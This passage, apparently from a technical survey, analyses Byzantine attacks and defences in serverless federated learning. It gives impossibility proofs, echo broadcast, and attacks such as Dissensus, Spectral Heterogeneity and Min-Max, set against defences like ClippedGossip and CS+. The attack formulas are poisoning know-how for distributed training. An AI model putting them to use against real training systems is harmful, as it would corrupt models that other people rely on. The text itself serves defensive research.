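The proof uses three groups of m clients each, C₁, C₂ and C₃. Each client is linked to everyone else in its group and to k clients in each of the other two. The attacker controls one entire group, and the honest clients do not know which.

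Suppose the clients in C₁ hold x and receive x from C₂ and y from C₃. If C₃ is Byzantine, all the honest clients agree on x, so their error is zero. An r-robust algorithm must keep it at zero, so C₁ must stay at x. But C₁ would receive the same messages if C₂ were Byzantine, so it must stay at x in that case too.

Now suppose C₁ holds x, C₂ holds y, and C₃ is Byzantine. C₃ tells C₁ that it holds x and tells C₂ that it holds y. Each honest group receives its own value from C₃ and a different value from the other honest group, so by the previous argument neither can change its value, however long they communicate.

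This argument depends on equivocation. If C₃ had to report x to everyone, C₂ would receive x from both of the other groups. At least one of them is honest, so C₂ would know that the true mean lies halfway between x and y and could safely move there. That would halve the average squared error.

In this network, the Byzantine weight is k and the algebraic connectivity of the honest part is 2k, which is exactly at the limit. Neither number depends on the group size m. With m = 1,000 and k = 10, the attacker controls a third of all clients, but each honest client has only 10 Byzantine neighbours and 1,009 honest ones. Even so, no algorithm can guarantee progress.

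If k = m, the network is complete. A complete network with links of weight w has μ₂ = w(n − f) and b = wf, so the condition 2b < μ₂ becomes

2f < n − f, or f < n/3

This is the classical limit for distributed systems without a trusted coordinator. With a server, robust rules have guarantees for any f below n/2.

Part of the gap between a third and a half comes from the definitions. A server's guarantee requires only that κ be finite, and the lower bound on κ, f/(n − 2f), reaches 1 when a third of the clients are Byzantine. Beyond that, even the best rule may return a vector farther from the honest mean than honest updates typically are. If the server also had to meet r < 1, it would fail at a third too. But it would still give all the honest clients the same model, whereas the honest groups in the proof cannot get any closer to each other. Allowing a larger r would not change this, because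 the argument that C₁ has to stay at x starts from an error of zero, which is still zero when multiplied by r.

Gaucher and colleagues add that, when 2b ≥ μ₂, the theorem shows only that every algorithm fails on some network with those values, not on all of them. A guarantee based on another property might cover particular networks with more Byzantine weight. They describe a plausible candidate, in which a single path joins two groups and neither of the two Byzantine clients touches that path. The connectivity is low, but they expect that an ideal rule could still bring the groups together.

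The condition is also hard to check in practice, because μ₂ describes only the honest part of the network and nobody knows which clients are honest. The same network may satisfy the condition if the Byzantine clients are well spread out and violate it if the attacker chose which clients to corrupt. Gaucher and colleagues' practical rule has a guarantee when 4b < μ₂, which in a complete network means that fewer than one client in five is Byzantine. They reach the limit of 2b < μ₂ only with a rule that requires knowing in advance which clients are Byzantine, and in 2025 they left open whether a practical rule could reach it too.

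### Making the attacker tell everyone the same thing

Digital signatures settle the dispute between P, Q and Z. If Z has to sign its vectors, P can show Q the 5 that Z signed. Two different vectors signed by Z for the same round prove that Z equivocated, but someone still has to compare the two vectors before anyone acts on them.

Reliable broadcast does this systematically. It guarantees that if two honest clients accept a vector from the same sender in the same round, they accept the same vector. Farhadkhani and colleagues use a version called signed echo broadcast:

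1. The sender signs its vector, labelled with its name and the round, and sends it to every other client.
2. Each recipient checks that the signature is valid and that this is the first vector it has received under that label. If so, it signs the vector and returns its signature.
3. Once more than (n + f)/2 clients have signed, including the sender, the sender distributes the collected signatures.
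4. Each recipient checks the signatures and accepts the vector.

With 16 clients, three of them Byzantine, a vector needs 10 signatures. A client that sends two versions would need 10 for each, or 20 in total, so at least four of the 16 clients would have to sign both. This can't happen, because only three are Byzantine and an honest client never signs a second version.

Byzantine clients may refuse to sign, so the protocol works only if the n − f honest clients can supply more than (n + f)/2 signatures by themselves, which requires n > 3f. The protocol therefore removes equivocation but still requires that fewer than one third of clients be Byzantine.

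It also doesn't stop a Byzantine client from sending the same false vector to everyone, as in the attacks on a server, or from sending nothing. If messages can be delayed, an honest client cannot wait for all of them, since some may never come. With 16 clients and three attackers, an honest client goes ahead after receiving 12 vectors from the others. Two honest clients may then average different sets of vectors and end up with different models, even though no client has equivocated.

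Agreement protocols deal with these remaining differences. According to Cambus and colleagues, exact agreement on one vector takes f + 1 synchronous communication rounds when there are f Byzantine clients, so with eight Byzantine clients every training round would need nine communication rounds. Cambus and colleagues instead use approximate agreement, which requires the honest clients' results to be close but not identical. Their clients exchange vectors with everyone several times per training round, and the number of exchanges grows with the logarithm of the training round number.

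Even approximate agreement is difficult for models with many parameters. The standard method keeps every result within the convex hull of the honest vectors, which requires f < n/(d + 1) for a model with d ≥ 2 parameters. A small network with 80,000 parameters would need more than 80,001 clients to tolerate one attacker. Cambus and colleagues avoid this requirement by using boxes aligned with the coordinate axes, and prove that their result approximates the geometric median of the honest vectors to within a factor of 2√d, or about 566 for the same network. In their experiments with one Byzantine client out of 10, the method could reach more than 78% accuracy in every setting. They assume reliable broadcast, so their attackers cannot send different updates to different clients.

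All these protocols assume that every client can reach every other. Signed echo broadcast takes about three times as many messages as just sending the vector, but most of the extra messages carry only signatures. Most of the communication comes from sending whole models to everyone. Among 1,000 clients, that means 999,000 copies per round, compared with 10,000 if each client has ten neighbours. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge the large amount of communication and leave sparse networks to future work.

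In a sparse network, clients would have to relay one another's signed models. Honest clients' messages would still get through as long as the honest part of the network was connected, but relaying would add back the communication that a sparse network is meant to avoid. In the example with two groups of 50, the single link between them would have to carry 50 models in each direction instead of one. Every client would also need to know the identity and signing key of every other client, including those it can't contact directly. He et al. regard this as impossible in general networks. That claim seems too strong for a company that can install keys on all its machines in advance, but the requirement is a serious obstacle for sensors or phones that know only their neighbours.

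For sparse networks, He and colleagues recommend adding random links. In their experiment with the divided digits, one extra link between the groups raised the spectral gap, a measure of how quickly gossip mixes information, from 0.0154 to 0.0286. ClippedGossip and plain gossip then learned faster. The trimmed mean and the geometric median stayed at 50%, because the other group's models still looked like outliers. They exceeded 50% only when clients also averaged random groups of the models they received before applying the rule.

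### Experiments in which the attackers do not equivocate

Some serverless experiments leave equivocation untested. Farhadkhani and colleagues propose MoNNA, which combines signed echo broadcast with client-side momentum and nearest-neighbour averaging. In each round, a client discards the f received models farthest from its own and averages the rest with its own. If at most one client in 11 is Byzantine, the average squared gradient falls to the order of

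√((S/T) · (1 + f)/n) + (f/n) · G²

where S is the variance of an honest gradient, T is the number of rounds and G² measures the differences between clients' data. The first term matches the result for client momentum with a server, and the second is the unavoidable cost of heterogeneity. Broadcast thus recovers the accuracy of a trusted server, but with a much lower tolerance for attackers. More exchanges per round raise the tolerance to just under one in five, at the price of more gradient computations.

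In the experiments, all the Byzantine clients broadcast one common vector

x̄ + ζ · a

where x̄ is the mean of the honest models, a is the direction of the attack and ζ is its strength. For ALIE, a is minus the honest spread. For Fall of Empires, it is −x̄, and sign flipping is the same attack with ζ fixed at 2. The attackers therefore reverse whole models instead of gradients. To imitate the worst delays, Farhadkhani and colleagues delivered the false vectors to every honest client first.

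MoNNA reached about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with three Byzantine clients out of 16, and about 95% on handwritten digits with five out of 26, close to training without an attack. In both cases about 19% of the clients were Byzantine, well above the one in 11 (about 9%) that the proof covers for a single exchange per round. Without momentum, the same averaging rule stayed at 10% accuracy.

Sending every client the same vector is a fair test of MoNNA, because MoNNA's broadcast protocol prevents equivocation. The comparison also included ClippedGossip, under an earlier name, and BRIDGE, a method based on the trimmed mean. Both are meant for sparse networks without such a protocol, so a real attacker could have done more damage by sending different vectors to different clients. Even with a common vector, BRIDGE stayed near 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under every attack, and ClippedGossip fell to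 10% under Fall of Empires and sign flipping. Earlier tests of such methods were weaker. According to Farhadkhani and colleagues, BRIDGE's designers had tested it only against clients that sent random vectors, and the designers of LEARN, another serverless method, had tested theirs with no attack at all.

Gaucher and colleagues started from the same code and changed the attackers. Each Byzantine client sends every honest neighbour a separate vector, built around that neighbour's own model instead of the overall honest mean, and searches for the most damaging attack strength for each target. In a sparse network, the overall mean can lie far from all the models in a particular neighbourhood. A rule that trims outliers would then remove a common vector built around that mean.

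## Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity: keeping honest clients from agreeing

Dissensus uses equivocation to keep honest clients from agreeing on a model. Each false message is a copy of the recipient's own model, shifted away from the models of its honest neighbours. Lie He and colleagues designed the attack as a version of Fall of Empires for networks without a server. There, clients exchange models instead of gradients, the Byzantine clients may have different honest neighbours, and there is no single honest mean to reverse. Dissensus therefore reverses each client's gossip step.

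Every Byzantine neighbour j of honest client i sends it

xⱼ = xᵢ − εᵢ · (Σ Wᵢₖ(xₖ − xᵢ) over honest neighbours k) / (Σ Wᵢⱼ over Byzantine neighbours j)

The upper sum is the step that client i would take towards its honest neighbours in ordinary gossip. The minus sign reverses the step and εᵢ scales it. Dividing by the Byzantine weight makes up for the limited share that client i gives to false messages. (The paper's appendix repeats the formula with the honest weight in the denominator. This must be a misprint, because only the Byzantine weight gives the cancellation that the appendix goes on to prove.)

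Under plain gossip, the honest and false contributions together give

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + (1 − εᵢ) · Σ Wᵢₖ(xₖ(t) − xᵢ(t)), summed over honest neighbours k

A strength between 0 and 1 slows the client's approach to its neighbours, a strength of 1 stops it, and a strength above 1 moves the client away from them. At strength 1, each client is in effect training alone. This does little harm if every client has enough data of the same kind, but a client that holds only images of the digits 0 to 4 will never learn the other five.

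The attacker needs the current models of all the target's honest neighbours. It can't always get them from the messages its own clients receive, because some of those neighbours may have no link to a Byzantine client.

### Three honest clients and one attacker

Suppose three honest clients hold the models 0, 3 and 6 in a complete network with one Byzantine client. Every weight is ¼, including the weight each client gives its own model.

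The client that holds 0 would move ¼ · 3 + ¼ · 6 = 2.25 towards the other two. The Byzantine weight is ¼, so at strength 1 the attacker sends this client 0 − 2.25/¼ = −9. The same calculation gives 15 for the client that holds 6. The client in the middle has equal pulls on both sides, so it receives its own value, 3. Each client then averages four numbers:

- the client holding 0 gets (0 + 3 + 6 − 9)/4 = 0
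- the client holding 3 gets (3 + 0 + 6 + 3)/4 = 3
- the client holding 6 gets (6 + 0 + 3 + 15)/4 = 6

Nobody moves, and the attacker can repeat the same messages for as long as it likes.

According to He and colleagues, a gossip step under Dissensus at strength 1 leaves a client where it was, but gossip in a fully connected network reaches the correct consensus despite the attack. These two properties seem to conflict in this example, where the network is fully connected but the clients stay at 0, 3 and 6.

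The proof of the second property sums the disturbances over all honest clients, and they cancel because the attack pushes client i away from client k exactly as hard as it pushes k away from i. This shows only that the attack doesn't change the honest average. In the example, the three false messages average (−9 + 3 + 15)/3 = 3, which is the honest mean. If the attacker had to send one message to everyone and sent this average, each client would compute (0 + 3 + 6 + 3)/4 = 3, and all would agree on the right value after one round. Dissensus is therefore harmless when all clients share a common average, as they do with a server. If the attacker can send different messages to different clients, a complete network does not protect plain gossip.

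The same cancellation occurs in sparse networks if the attacker uses one strength for every target. The mean of the honest models then does not change, and the attack does damage only by making those models disagree. Fall of Empires and A Little Is Enough, by contrast, harm training by shifting the average.

### Hiding the false message

The value −9 is conspicuous to a client that also receives 3 and 6. Suppose that each client now discards the neighbour's model farthest from its own and gossips with the other two. The table compares this simple defence with plain gossip for the two outer clients:

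| Strength | False messages to the clients holding 0 and 6 | New models, plain gossip | New models, farthest neighbour discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.7 and 8.7 | 1.58 and 4.43 | 0.08 and 5.93 |
| 0.5 | −4.5 and 10.5 | 1.13 and 4.88 | −0.38 and 6.38 |
| 1 | −9 and 15 | 0 and 6 | 2.25 and 3.75 |
| 1.5 | −13.5 and 19.5 | −1.13 and 7.13 | 2.25 and 3.75 |

At strength 1, the defence makes these two clients discard the false message and take the full honest step. At strength 0.5, the false value of −4.5 is closer to 0 than the honest 6, so the first client discards the 6 and keeps the false value. The two outer clients then move apart, whereas under plain gossip the same messages would only have halved their progress.

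A second attacker also makes the messages less conspicuous. In a complete network of five clients, two of them Byzantine, with all weights equal to ⅕, each attacker needs to send only −4.5 to hold the first client at 0.

An earlier attack lacks this flexibility. In the zero-sum attack, which Jie Peng and Qing Ling proposed in 2020, each Byzantine neighbour of client i sends

xⱼ = −(Σ xₖ over honest neighbours k) / (number of Byzantine neighbours)

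so that the models client i receives add up to zero. In the example, the attacker would send −9, −6 and −3. The first message matches the one from Dissensus only because its target happens to hold 0. If we add 100 to every honest model, the clients disagree exactly as much as before, and Dissensus sends 91, 103 and 115. The zero-sum attack sends −209, −206 and −203, and plain gossip drags the clients down to 25, 25.75 and 26.5.

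He and colleagues note that such distant messages are easy to detect. The zero-sum attack also ignores the mixing weights and has no adjustable strength. They still say that it cancels the progress of gossip, as Dissensus does. With equal weights, however, the formula leaves a client's model unchanged only if it is already zero, and otherwise pulls it towards zero.

### How ClippedGossip chooses its limit

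In ClippedGossip, the defence that He and colleagues published with the attack, the limit τᵢ on each neighbour's pull is the clipping radius. Their theory sets it by

τᵢ² = (1/bᵢ) · Σ Wᵢₖ‖xᵢ − xₖ‖², summed over honest neighbours k

where bᵢ is the Byzantine weight around client i, and the distances are expected values over the random training samples.

The formula sets the radius τᵢ so that the bounds on two errors are equal. Byzantine neighbours can move the client by at most bᵢτᵢ. Clipping also shortens honest differences longer than τᵢ, which adds an error of at most Σ Wᵢₖ‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/τᵢ. A larger radius raises the first bound and lowers the second.

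For the client holding 0 in the example, τᵢ² = (¼ · 9 + ¼ · 36)/¼ = 45, so the radius is about 6.7. The client keeps the honest differences of 3 and 6, cuts the false −9 to −6.7, and moves to 0.57. The attacker gains nothing by sending −13.5 instead, because the client cuts that to −6.7 as well.

He and colleagues prove that, with suitable radii, one step multiplies the average squared distance of the honest models from their old mean by at most

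(1 − γ + c√b)²

where b is again the largest Byzantine weight, γ is the spectral gap of the honest network and c is a constant. The guarantee shows progress only if γ is larger than c√b. When the clients also train, the squared gradient falls to the order of (b/γ²) · G², where G² again measures the differences between the clients' data. Halving the spectral gap therefore makes the guaranteed error four times as large.

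To test this ratio, He and colleagues set up four honest clients, two holding 0 and two holding 200, and attached Byzantine clients to the two in the middle. The attackers used Dissensus at a strength of only 0.05. ClippedGossip's final error rose almost linearly with b/γ², while neither b nor γ alone predicted it. The median and the ordinary trimmed mean could not bring the two pairs to agreement, which He and colleagues attribute to how they had arranged the honest values.

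The formula for the radius requires a client to know which of its neighbours are honest. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, point out that this contradicts the basic assumption of the problem. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) make the same objection in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*.

He and colleagues offer a practical substitute, which computes the radius from a client's nearest neighbours and leaves out the most distant ones. They say it gives a slightly smaller radius than the theory requires, which slows agreement. Their proofs don't cover it. They also tried fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 and found that the choice made little difference, but that test used bit flipping, label flipping and A Little Is Enough, not Dissensus.

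### Two cliques that drift apart

The main test of Dissensus used a dumbbell network, in which a narrow connection joins two tightly linked groups (cliques), as in the two-worlds proof. The network had 11 honest clients and between zero and three Byzantine ones. The honest clients trained with ClippedGossip for 1,500 rounds to classify handwritten digits, while the Byzantine clients attacked at strength 1.5. Across runs, He and colleagues adjusted the weights so that the honest part of the network always mixed equally fast, while the largest Byzantine weight around a client could rise from zero to one half.

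Accuracy fell significantly as the Byzantine weight rose. At high weights, the average of all honest models also did worse than the average within either clique. Without an attack, averaging more models should help, because the two cliques share what they have learned. He et al. conclude that the cliques had become practically disconnected and were settling on different solutions. If two neural networks have very different parameters, the average of those parameters may work badly even when each network works well.

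A defence can cause the same failure without any attacker. In another experiment, two cliques of ten clients trained on CIFAR-10 with identical data distributions and no Byzantine clients. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, the average model within each clique exceeded 80% accuracy, but the average over both cliques stayed below 30%. As with the divided digits, these rules had cut the cliques off from each other. Low accuracy for the overall average proves that Dissensus has succeeded only if a run without attackers shows that the rule can bring the cliques together.

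The position of the attackers matters too. He and colleagues added two Dissensus attackers to a dumbbell network of ten honest clients, away from the link between the two cliques. ClippedGossip brought the cliques to agreement even though they held different data, while the geometric median and the trimmed mean failed again. An attacker that can choose which clients to corrupt could instead concentrate on those at the link.

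ClippedGossip also withstood Dissensus when Byzantine clients outnumbered honest ones 11 to 5. The honest clients formed a ring. One had three Byzantine neighbours, and the other four had two each. The attack strength was again 1.5. He et al. credit the result to each client's trust in its own model. The data probably helped too, because all five clients drew from the same distribution, so a client isolated by the attack could still learn the whole task by itself.

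### Dissensus as gossip in reverse

He and colleagues arrived at Dissensus by adapting an existing attack. Gaucher and colleagues derive the same direction from a calculation. They measure disagreement by

H = Σ wᵢₖ‖xᵢ − xₖ‖², summed over the links between honest clients

and ask which small push on each client would increase H the most after the next round. For client i, the answer is the direction

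aᵢ = Σ wᵢₖ(xᵢ − xₖ), summed over honest neighbours k

which points away from its neighbours, as in Dissensus. The step that reduces H fastest is the opposite one, towards the neighbours, and that is the step gossip takes. Gossip is thus gradient descent on the disagreement, and Dissensus adds a step of gradient ascent. The derivation is a first-order approximation and holds for small gossip steps.

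This makes Dissensus the best attack for one round, but gossip runs for many rounds. Take again two groups of 50 honest clients with one link between them, where every client in the first group holds 1 and every client in the second holds −1. Suppose each honest client also has a Byzantine neighbour. 98 of the 100 clients hold the same value as all their honest neighbours, so their aᵢ is zero and the attacker sends back each client's own model. Dissensus pushes only the two clients at the ends of the link. Gossip within each group then spreads each push over 50 clients, so each client ends up with a fiftieth of it.

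The attacker would do better to push every client in the first group upwards and every client in the second downwards. Gossip within a group cannot remove a push that all its members share. Only the single link between the groups can reduce the push, and it does so slowly.

### Pushing along the weakest split

Spectral Heterogeneity, the attack that Gaucher and colleagues propose, finds such a pattern in any network. It relies on the eigenvectors of the Laplacian of the honest network, which are basic patterns of disagreement that gossip shrinks independently of one another. With a step size of η, each round of plain gossip multiplies a pattern by 1 − ημ, where μ is its eigenvalue. After s rounds, the factor is

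(1 − ημ)ˢ

so the pattern with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue lasts longest. That eigenvalue is the algebraic connectivity μ₂ from the breakdown theorem, and its eigenvector is the Fiedler vector, which we can write as e.

The Fiedler vector assigns a number eᵢ to each honest client. Clients at opposite ends of the network get the largest positive and negative numbers, and the signs divide the network into two parts with relatively weak links between them. *Spectral Gradient Iterative Edge Attack for Synchronization Suppression in Complex Networks* (2025) uses these signs to split a network into two communities before choosing which links to cut. Spectral Heterogeneity instead pushes the models on the two sides apart without changing the links.

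In the network of two groups, e is about 0.1 for every client in the first group and −0.1 for every client in the second. Its eigenvalue is about 0.038, while every other non-zero eigenvalue is at least 50. At the largest step size that Gaucher and colleagues' analysis allows, about 1/52, one round of gossip removes at least about 96% of the disagreement within a group, but only 0.07% of the disagreement between the groups.

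The attack direction for client i is

aᵢ = eᵢ · (Σ eₖxₖ), summed over all honest clients k

The sum measures how far the two sides already differ, and eᵢ determines the direction and size of the push on client i. In the example, the sum is about 100 · 0.1 = 10, so aᵢ is about 1 for every client in the first group and −1 for every client in the second. A Byzantine neighbour sends xᵢ + ζᵢ · aᵢ, with a separate strength ζᵢ for each target.

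Spectral Heterogeneity requires more knowledge than Dissensus. The attacker needs the links and weights of the entire honest network to compute e, and every honest client's model to compute the sum, whereas Dissensus needs only information from the target's neighbourhood.

### Four attacks on sparse networks

Gaucher and colleagues compared Spectral Heterogeneity with Dissensus, A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires, fitting all four attacks to each target as described earlier.

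The network for the main experiment had two cliques of 13 honest clients. Each client had eight links to the other clique, so the cliques were much more strongly connected than in a dumbbell. Every link had weight 1, so the Byzantine weight b was the number of Byzantine neighbours of each honest client, which ranged from 1 to 11. The algebraic connectivity μ₂ was 16, so by the breakdown theorem no guarantee in terms of b and μ₂ can cover eight or more Byzantine neighbours.

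Four defences took part:

| Defence | What an honest client does | Byzantine neighbours its proof allows in this network |
|---|---|---|
| CS₊ | Shortens the 2b longest differences to the length of the 2b-th longest | 3 |
| Geometric trimming (GTS) | Discards the b longest differences | 1 |
| ClippedGossip, practical version | Clips at a radius it computes from its nearest neighbours | None |
| Iterative Outlier Scissors (IOS) | Repeatedly removes the model farthest from the average of the rest | None |

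The figures in the last column follow from the conditions that Gaucher and colleagues state for each rule. ClippedGossip's theoretical radius would allow one Byzantine neighbour. IOS, which Wu, Chen and Ling proposed in 2023, has a condition that gets harder to meet as the number of honest clients grows. With 26 honest clients, IOS would need a connectivity of about 41 to tolerate a single Byzantine neighbour.

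The clients trained on handwritten digits for 300 rounds, with one gossip step per round, batches of 64 images and a momentum coefficient of 0.9. Their data contained different mixtures of the ten digits. Spectral Heterogeneity did more damage to the training loss than Dissensus or A Little Is Enough against the ClippedGossip, geometric trimming and IOS defences. The CS₊ defence was highly resilient to the attacks in this setting. Each configuration ran only once and the results are shown as curves, so small differences between attacks mean little.

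The example with 0, 3 and 6 suggests that CS₊ did better than trimming because clipping keeps part of an honest neighbour's influence even when that neighbour is the farthest away. With one Byzantine neighbour, CS₊ shortens the two longest differences to the length of the second longest. For the client holding 0, a false message of −9 gives differences of 3, 6 and −9, which become 3, 6 and −6, so the client moves up by 3/4 = 0.75. A false message of −4.5 gives clipped differences of 3, 4.5 and −4.5, and the client moves by the same amount. No strength of Dissensus reduces this movement below 0.75, whereas the client that discarded its farthest neighbour moved backwards at strength 0.5.

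Gaucher and colleagues also gave the same 26 clients an averaging task without training. The two cliques started around opposite points, +5 and −5 in the first of five coordinates, and had 100 rounds to agree. Gaucher and colleagues ran each setting six times. From all their experiments, they conclude that their theory correctly ranks the breakdown points of the existing methods, and that some rules, including the nearest-neighbour averaging used in MoNNA, fail before the number of attackers reaches the theoretical limit.

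A third set of experiments used random networks of 20 honest clients, each with four Byzantine neighbours. The probability of a link between two honest clients varied from about 0.25 to 1. With four Byzantine neighbours, no general guarantee is possible unless the connectivity exceeds 8, and the proof for CS₊ requires it to exceed 16. The complete network of 20 clients has a connectivity of 20, so the proof covers only the densest of these networks.

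The CIFAR-10 experiment used two cliques of eight honest clients, with six links from each client to the other clique and a connectivity of 12. Training took 5,000 rounds with a momentum coefficient of 0.99, and the clients' data were more alike than in the digit experiment. The captions give one Byzantine neighbour per honest client, while the table of settings gives three. The discrepancy matters because the proofs for CS₊ and geometric trimming cover one Byzantine neighbour in this network but not three.

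Gaucher and colleagues report both training loss and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 because a change in the loss did not always affect the accuracy, particularly under Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity. Reporting only accuracy could therefore hide some of these attacks' effects on training.

### Where Dissensus was the weaker attack

The 2024 companion paper on clipped gossip had already compared the two attacks on averaging tasks. Gaucher and colleagues used a complete network of 20 clients, varied the share that were Byzantine, and measured the error after 30 rounds, averaged over 200 random starts. Spectral Heterogeneity did significantly more damage than Dissensus, as did a much simpler attack that pushed every honest client in the same fixed direction every round.

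The fixed push succeeds because gossip reduces differences between clients, so it cannot undo a shift that they all share. Dissensus pushes clients on opposite sides of the mean in opposite directions, so much of its effect on the mean cancels. The advantage of Spectral Heterogeneity is more surprising, because all non-zero eigenvalues of a complete network with equal weights are equal, which leaves no weakest split to exploit. The attack may gain from dividing the clients the same way in every round, while the directions of Dissensus change with the clients' positions.

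The paper also tested a sparse network. Fifteen honest clients formed a toroidal grid, and a sixteenth was linked to all of them. Each honest client had two Byzantine neighbours. Spectral Heterogeneity was the only attack that disrupted ClippedGossip's practical rule, so a test with Dissensus alone would have made the defence look safe.

The same experiments suggest that the practical rule clips too few models. In the version that Gaucher and colleagues tested, a client with N Byzantine neighbours clips N + 1 of the models it receives. Their own rule clips 2N, like CS₊. The two rules are identical for N = 1, but clipping 2N gave a smaller error under the worst attack when the complete network had more Byzantine clients.

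### Changing neighbours every round

Spectral Heterogeneity exploits a weak split that persists from one round to the next, which a constantly changing network does not have. El Mrini and colleagues propose Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), in which each client requests models from a new random set of s other clients in every round and combines them with its own by a robust rule. Because the recipient chooses whom to ask, a Byzantine client cannot send its model to everyone. It can still send different models to different clients, and the convergence proof allows for an omniscient attacker that does so.

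The proof needs a limit on how many Byzantine clients any honest client draws in any round. A simple sufficient condition for such a limit to hold throughout training with probability p is

s ≥ ⌈max{1/(½ − f/n)², 3n/f} · ln(4T(n − f)/(1 − p))⌉ + 2

where T is the number of rounds and ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. The required s grows only with the logarithm of the number of clients. For 100,000 clients, a fifth of them Byzantine, 1,000 rounds and p = 0.99, each client has to contact 365 others per round. For 100 clients with the same settings, the formula asks for 262, more clients than exist, so this version of the guarantee is useful only in large networks.

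In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with up to 20% of the clients Byzantine, RPEL was about as accurate as methods in which every client contacts every other. It was also more robust than methods with fixed neighbours that used the same amount of communication.

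## How attacks are adapted to the aggregation rule

All four attacks build a false update in the same way. The attacker takes a reference vector that would pass as normal and moves away from it:

false update = reference + ζ · a

where a is the direction of the move and ζ is the attack strength.

| Attack | Reference | Direction a | Strength ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | The client's own gradient vⱼ | −vⱼ | 1 + ε |
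| Fall of Empires | The honest mean v̄ | −v̄ | 1 + ε |
| A Little Is Enough | The honest mean v̄ | −σ or +σ | z |
| Dissensus | The recipient's own model xᵢ | Away from its honest neighbours, divided by the Byzantine weight | εᵢ |

Adapting an attack to a rule means choosing the direction and strength that do the most damage under that rule. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) tried three directions for attacks of this form on a server: −v̄ scaled to length 1, −σ, and −sign(v̄), which pushes every coordinate against the honest mean by the same amount. The best direction depended on the task. Against Krum, the first direction reduced a classifier of shopping records (the Purchase dataset) to random guessing, but it raised accuracy on handwritten digits.

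The strength is harder to choose, and the methods for choosing it differ in how much the attacker has to know.

### A fixed strength

The simplest method is to fix the attack's strength in advance. For A Little Is Enough, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses z = 1.5, while *Byzantine-Robust Muon* uses z = 0.1.

In *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) work out when such a shift reverses a coordinate's sign. Suppose the coordinate's honest mean is μ > 0 and the attackers send μ − zσ. If the median returns the false value, the sign changes when z exceeds μ/σ. With f attackers among n clients, a plain average moves only f/n as far, so z has to exceed (n/f) · μ/σ. For 5 attackers among 25 clients and z = 0.1, the attack can reverse coordinates whose mean is below 0.1σ under the median,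 but only those below 0.02σ under the average.

Subtracting z · σ can reverse only positive coordinates. Where the honest mean is negative, it pushes the model further in the direction it was already going. A sign-aware version corrects this by sending, in coordinate k,

v̄ₖ − z · sign(v̄ₖ) · σₖ

which always pushes against the honest mean. The price is some of the persistence that makes the original attack work, because the sign of a small, noisy mean changes from round to round.

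### A limit taken from the honest updates

An attacker that sees the honest updates but does not know the rule can still guess what most rules tolerate. Robust rules tend to reject updates that lie outside the honest cluster, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr look for the largest strength that keeps the false update inside it. They propose two versions. With u = v̄ + ζ · a, and i and j running over the honest clients, Min-Max solves

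maximise ζ subject to maxᵢ ‖u − vᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖

so that no honest update is farther from the false one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum solves

maximise ζ subject to Σᵢ ‖u − vᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The Min-Sum condition holds for a vector u exactly when u is no farther from the honest mean v̄ than the farthest honest update is. This is because the sum of squared distances from u to the honest updates equals a constant that doesn't depend on u, plus (n − f) · ‖u − v̄‖².

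In the earlier example, the honest numbers are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, with a mean of 4. If the attacker pushes downwards, Min-Max allows a false value as low as 1, because the false value may be at most 8 from the 9, and 8 is the largest distance between two honest numbers. Min-Sum allows a value as low as −1, because the false value may be as far from the mean as the 9 is, a distance of 5. Min-Sum is therefore looser here, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it as the stricter of the two. Which one is stricter depends on the honest updates. Min-Sum is stricter, for example, if the honest updates form two opposed groups and the attacker moves at right angles to the line between them.

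For long vectors with independent noise of typical length s, both methods give about the same answer. Two honest updates are typically √2 · s apart, and a false update that has moved a distance ζ from the mean is √(s² + ζ²) from an honest one, so ζ can be about s. In the direction of A Little Is Enough this means z ≈ 1. In the direction of Fall of Empires it means

ε ≈ s/‖v̄‖ − 1

The table compares this with the earlier estimates of the largest ε that Krum accepts from 11 attackers among 25 clients:

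| Noise, as a multiple of the honest mean's length | ε from Min-Max | Largest ε that Krum accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 9 | 10.7 |

Not knowing the rule hurts the attacker most when the noise is small. If the noise has a smaller norm than the honest mean, ε is negative, and the attacker sends a shortened update that still points in the right direction.

Min-Max and Min-Sum, two new distance-limited attacks, did well in noisy training. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with attackers that knew only their own clients' updates. A Little Is Enough lowered accuracy by 30.0 points, while Min-Max and Min-Sum lowered it by 44.5. Tailoring the attack to the aggregation rule lowered accuracy by only about one more point.

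*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that Min-Max has little effect in a setting common in practice, where clients train for several passes over their data before reporting. With five passes per round and a fifth of the clients malicious, Min-Max in the direction −v̄ was ineffective on Purchase and on handwritten characters, even though the server used a plain average. On Purchase, the resulting ε ranged from −1 to 2, but an effective attack needed more than 2. The estimate above suggests that this happens because long local training moves the clients far in a shared direction, so their differences are small compared with the honest mean, and a bound taken from those differences is tight.

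Larger strengths chosen by hand did work. The table gives percent accuracy on Purchase, where a plain average reached 85.5% without an attack:

| Rule | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.3 | 18.4 | 0.4 |
| MultiKrum | 26.3 | 27.5 | 14.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.6 | 42.2 | 37.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.2 | 57.8 | 52.1 |

The server picked ten clients per round, two of them malicious on average, so the plain average's critical strength is ε = 4. At ε = 3, the plain average performs much better than MultiKrum and the median, but at ε = 5 it is useless.

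The *FedReview* result covers only the direction −v̄. In the direction −σ, Min-Max still gives z ≈ 1 regardless of the length of the honest mean, although a shift of σ also does less harm when the honest clients agree closely.

### Fitting the size to the rule

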